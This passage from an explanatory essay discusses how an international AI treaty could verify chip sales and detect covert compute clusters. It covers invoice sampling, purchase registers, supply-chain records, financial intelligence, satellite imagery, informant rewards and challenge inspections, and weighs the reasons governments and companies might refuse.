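Inspectors can look for false invoices by checking a random sample. If 1% of a seller's invoices name a false customer, and inspectors can recognise a false one, checking 100 gives them a 63% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 gives them a 95% chance. But if the seller puts the whole secret sale on a single invoice out of 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. Checking all the largest invoices would help. To detect a sale that was never invoiced, inspectors would have to compare the factory's output with its total sales.

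Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of every size down to 16 H100s. They rate it as only somewhat useful to national authorities for clusters of 100 H100s or fewer. The difference is surprising because the national authorities would have the complete records. The higher rating for international inspectors is hard to justify if the government they are inspecting controls the seller.

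The draft treaty uses financial measures mainly to punish violations. Under it, countries should normally try steps such as trade sanctions and asset restrictions before sabotage or military action. The treaty does not include financial intelligence, and neither does *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Both proposals would, however, track chip production and keep a register of where chips are.

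Harack and colleagues treat intelligence gathering as a way to check that a country's declarations are complete. They do not think it can give one country reliable, continuous knowledge of what another's data centres are computing. For that, they want the inspected country to cooperate, with special hardware in its data centres. They conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious work.

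### What could an agreement add?

A register of purchases would be the simplest addition. Scher and Thiergart describe one in which owners declare their chips and where they are located, and every sale requires an update. They think governments could set it up within a year. The buyer and the seller would each report the sale, so if the buyer did not declare it, the seller's report would have no match. The register would miss a sale if a state-owned buyer and seller both failed to report it.

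Auditors could then compare the register with records from several stages of production:

| Records | What auditors could compare |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of chip-making machines and materials | The factory's purchases with its declared production |
| Memory makers | Memory delivered with the number of finished chips |
| Chip and server makers | Serial numbers, invoices and payments with buyers' declarations |
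| Suppliers of cooling and power equipment | Delivery addresses with declared data centres |

Baker and colleagues suggest that private records from data-centre suppliers could reveal hidden sites. These records are more useful than bank records for locating a site, because a supplier has to know where to deliver equipment such as a 20-tonne chiller.

Member states could also set up a shared financial unit. None of the verification studies includes a design for one, but the draft treaty includes an office that would receive and protect intelligence from member states, and a financial team could work there. For each sale above the treaty's threshold, the team could receive the number of chips, the companies involved, the date and the amount paid. It could ask for bank records only when two declarations disagreed. Under the draft treaty, the government concerned would have 36 hours to acknowledge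 a question and five days to answer it.

Harack and colleagues propose a technique for AI computations that could also make a chip maker's sales records harder to alter. Each month, the company would publish a short code calculated from its sales ledger. Nobody could read the ledger from the code, but inspectors who were later shown the ledger could recalculate the code and check that nothing had changed. This would stop a government from rewriting old records after an investigation began, although it could still order the company to enter false information from the start.

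A covert training run could start and finish between quarterly audits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s could reach their proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, and that 1,000 could reach it in 12 days. But the treaty would also ban large unmonitored clusters, so inspectors could act on missing chips without waiting for evidence of a training run.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a different arrangement. Developers would notify either their own government or an international body before large training runs, and computing providers would check that they had done so before giving them access. If the developer is itself a government, other countries would get information only if the notice went to the international body.

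### Why would governments refuse?

Sales records could show how many chips a country's army and intelligence agencies have, and perhaps where they keep them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic information about location or computing capacity can reveal strategic secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that a government can admit inspectors without showing them anything else.

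Payment data would reveal more than how many chips a government bought. If China gave a shared unit the bank records for its chip purchases, American officials might learn which companies and banks help China avoid unrelated sanctions. China would have good reason to expect new sanctions against those companies and banks. The United States might also be unwilling to show China which contractors buy computers for its intelligence agencies.

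The draft treaty makes this problem worse. Its technical body would have to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, so a third country that submitted its purchase records would be giving them to both governments.

Companies would object too. Nvidia's ledger shows what each customer pays, and a leak could help competitors and customers who want a discount. Leaving prices out of the routine reports would reduce this risk, but auditors could then no longer compare the money received with the chips delivered, unless they could request the prices in suspicious cases.

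A government may also refuse because it expects the others to cheat. If the Chinese records come from companies that the state can command, American negotiators may see little value in them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing an agreement at home.

### Confirming a financial lead

Suppose sales records show that a provincial research institute received 10,000 H100s, but the institute has declared no data centre. This could be a secret project, a clerical error or an unrecorded resale. Investigators would need a different kind of evidence to tell which.

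Satellite images are a good next step because they need no cooperation from the suspected state. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs industrial cooling. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers would stand out in the images.

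Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed every smaller one. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. A state could also hide a larger site, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

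Analysts can use a financial lead to decide where to look in satellite images. An invoice for chillers, for example, might give the site's address. The images can also show that a lead is wrong, if the chips' declared destination turns out to be an ordinary commercial data centre.

**Electricity use** could show whether the site is running, but it would not be enough to identify the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than the 10 megawatts this cluster needs. Many factories also use more than that. The suspected state controls the meter readings, but satellite images can show large power lines. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

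Insiders can explain what invoices and images do not show, such as what the chips are for and who ordered them. Besides researchers, an accountant at the institute or an employee of the state bank might know about the purchase. Scher proposes rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for people who inform on their own government and for their families.

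Inspectors could settle the matter by counting the chips. Under the draft treaty, the host country would have to admit them within 24 hours of a formal decision to inspect, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 inspections of this kind a year. But that decision would require consensus on the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, however good the financial evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested one.
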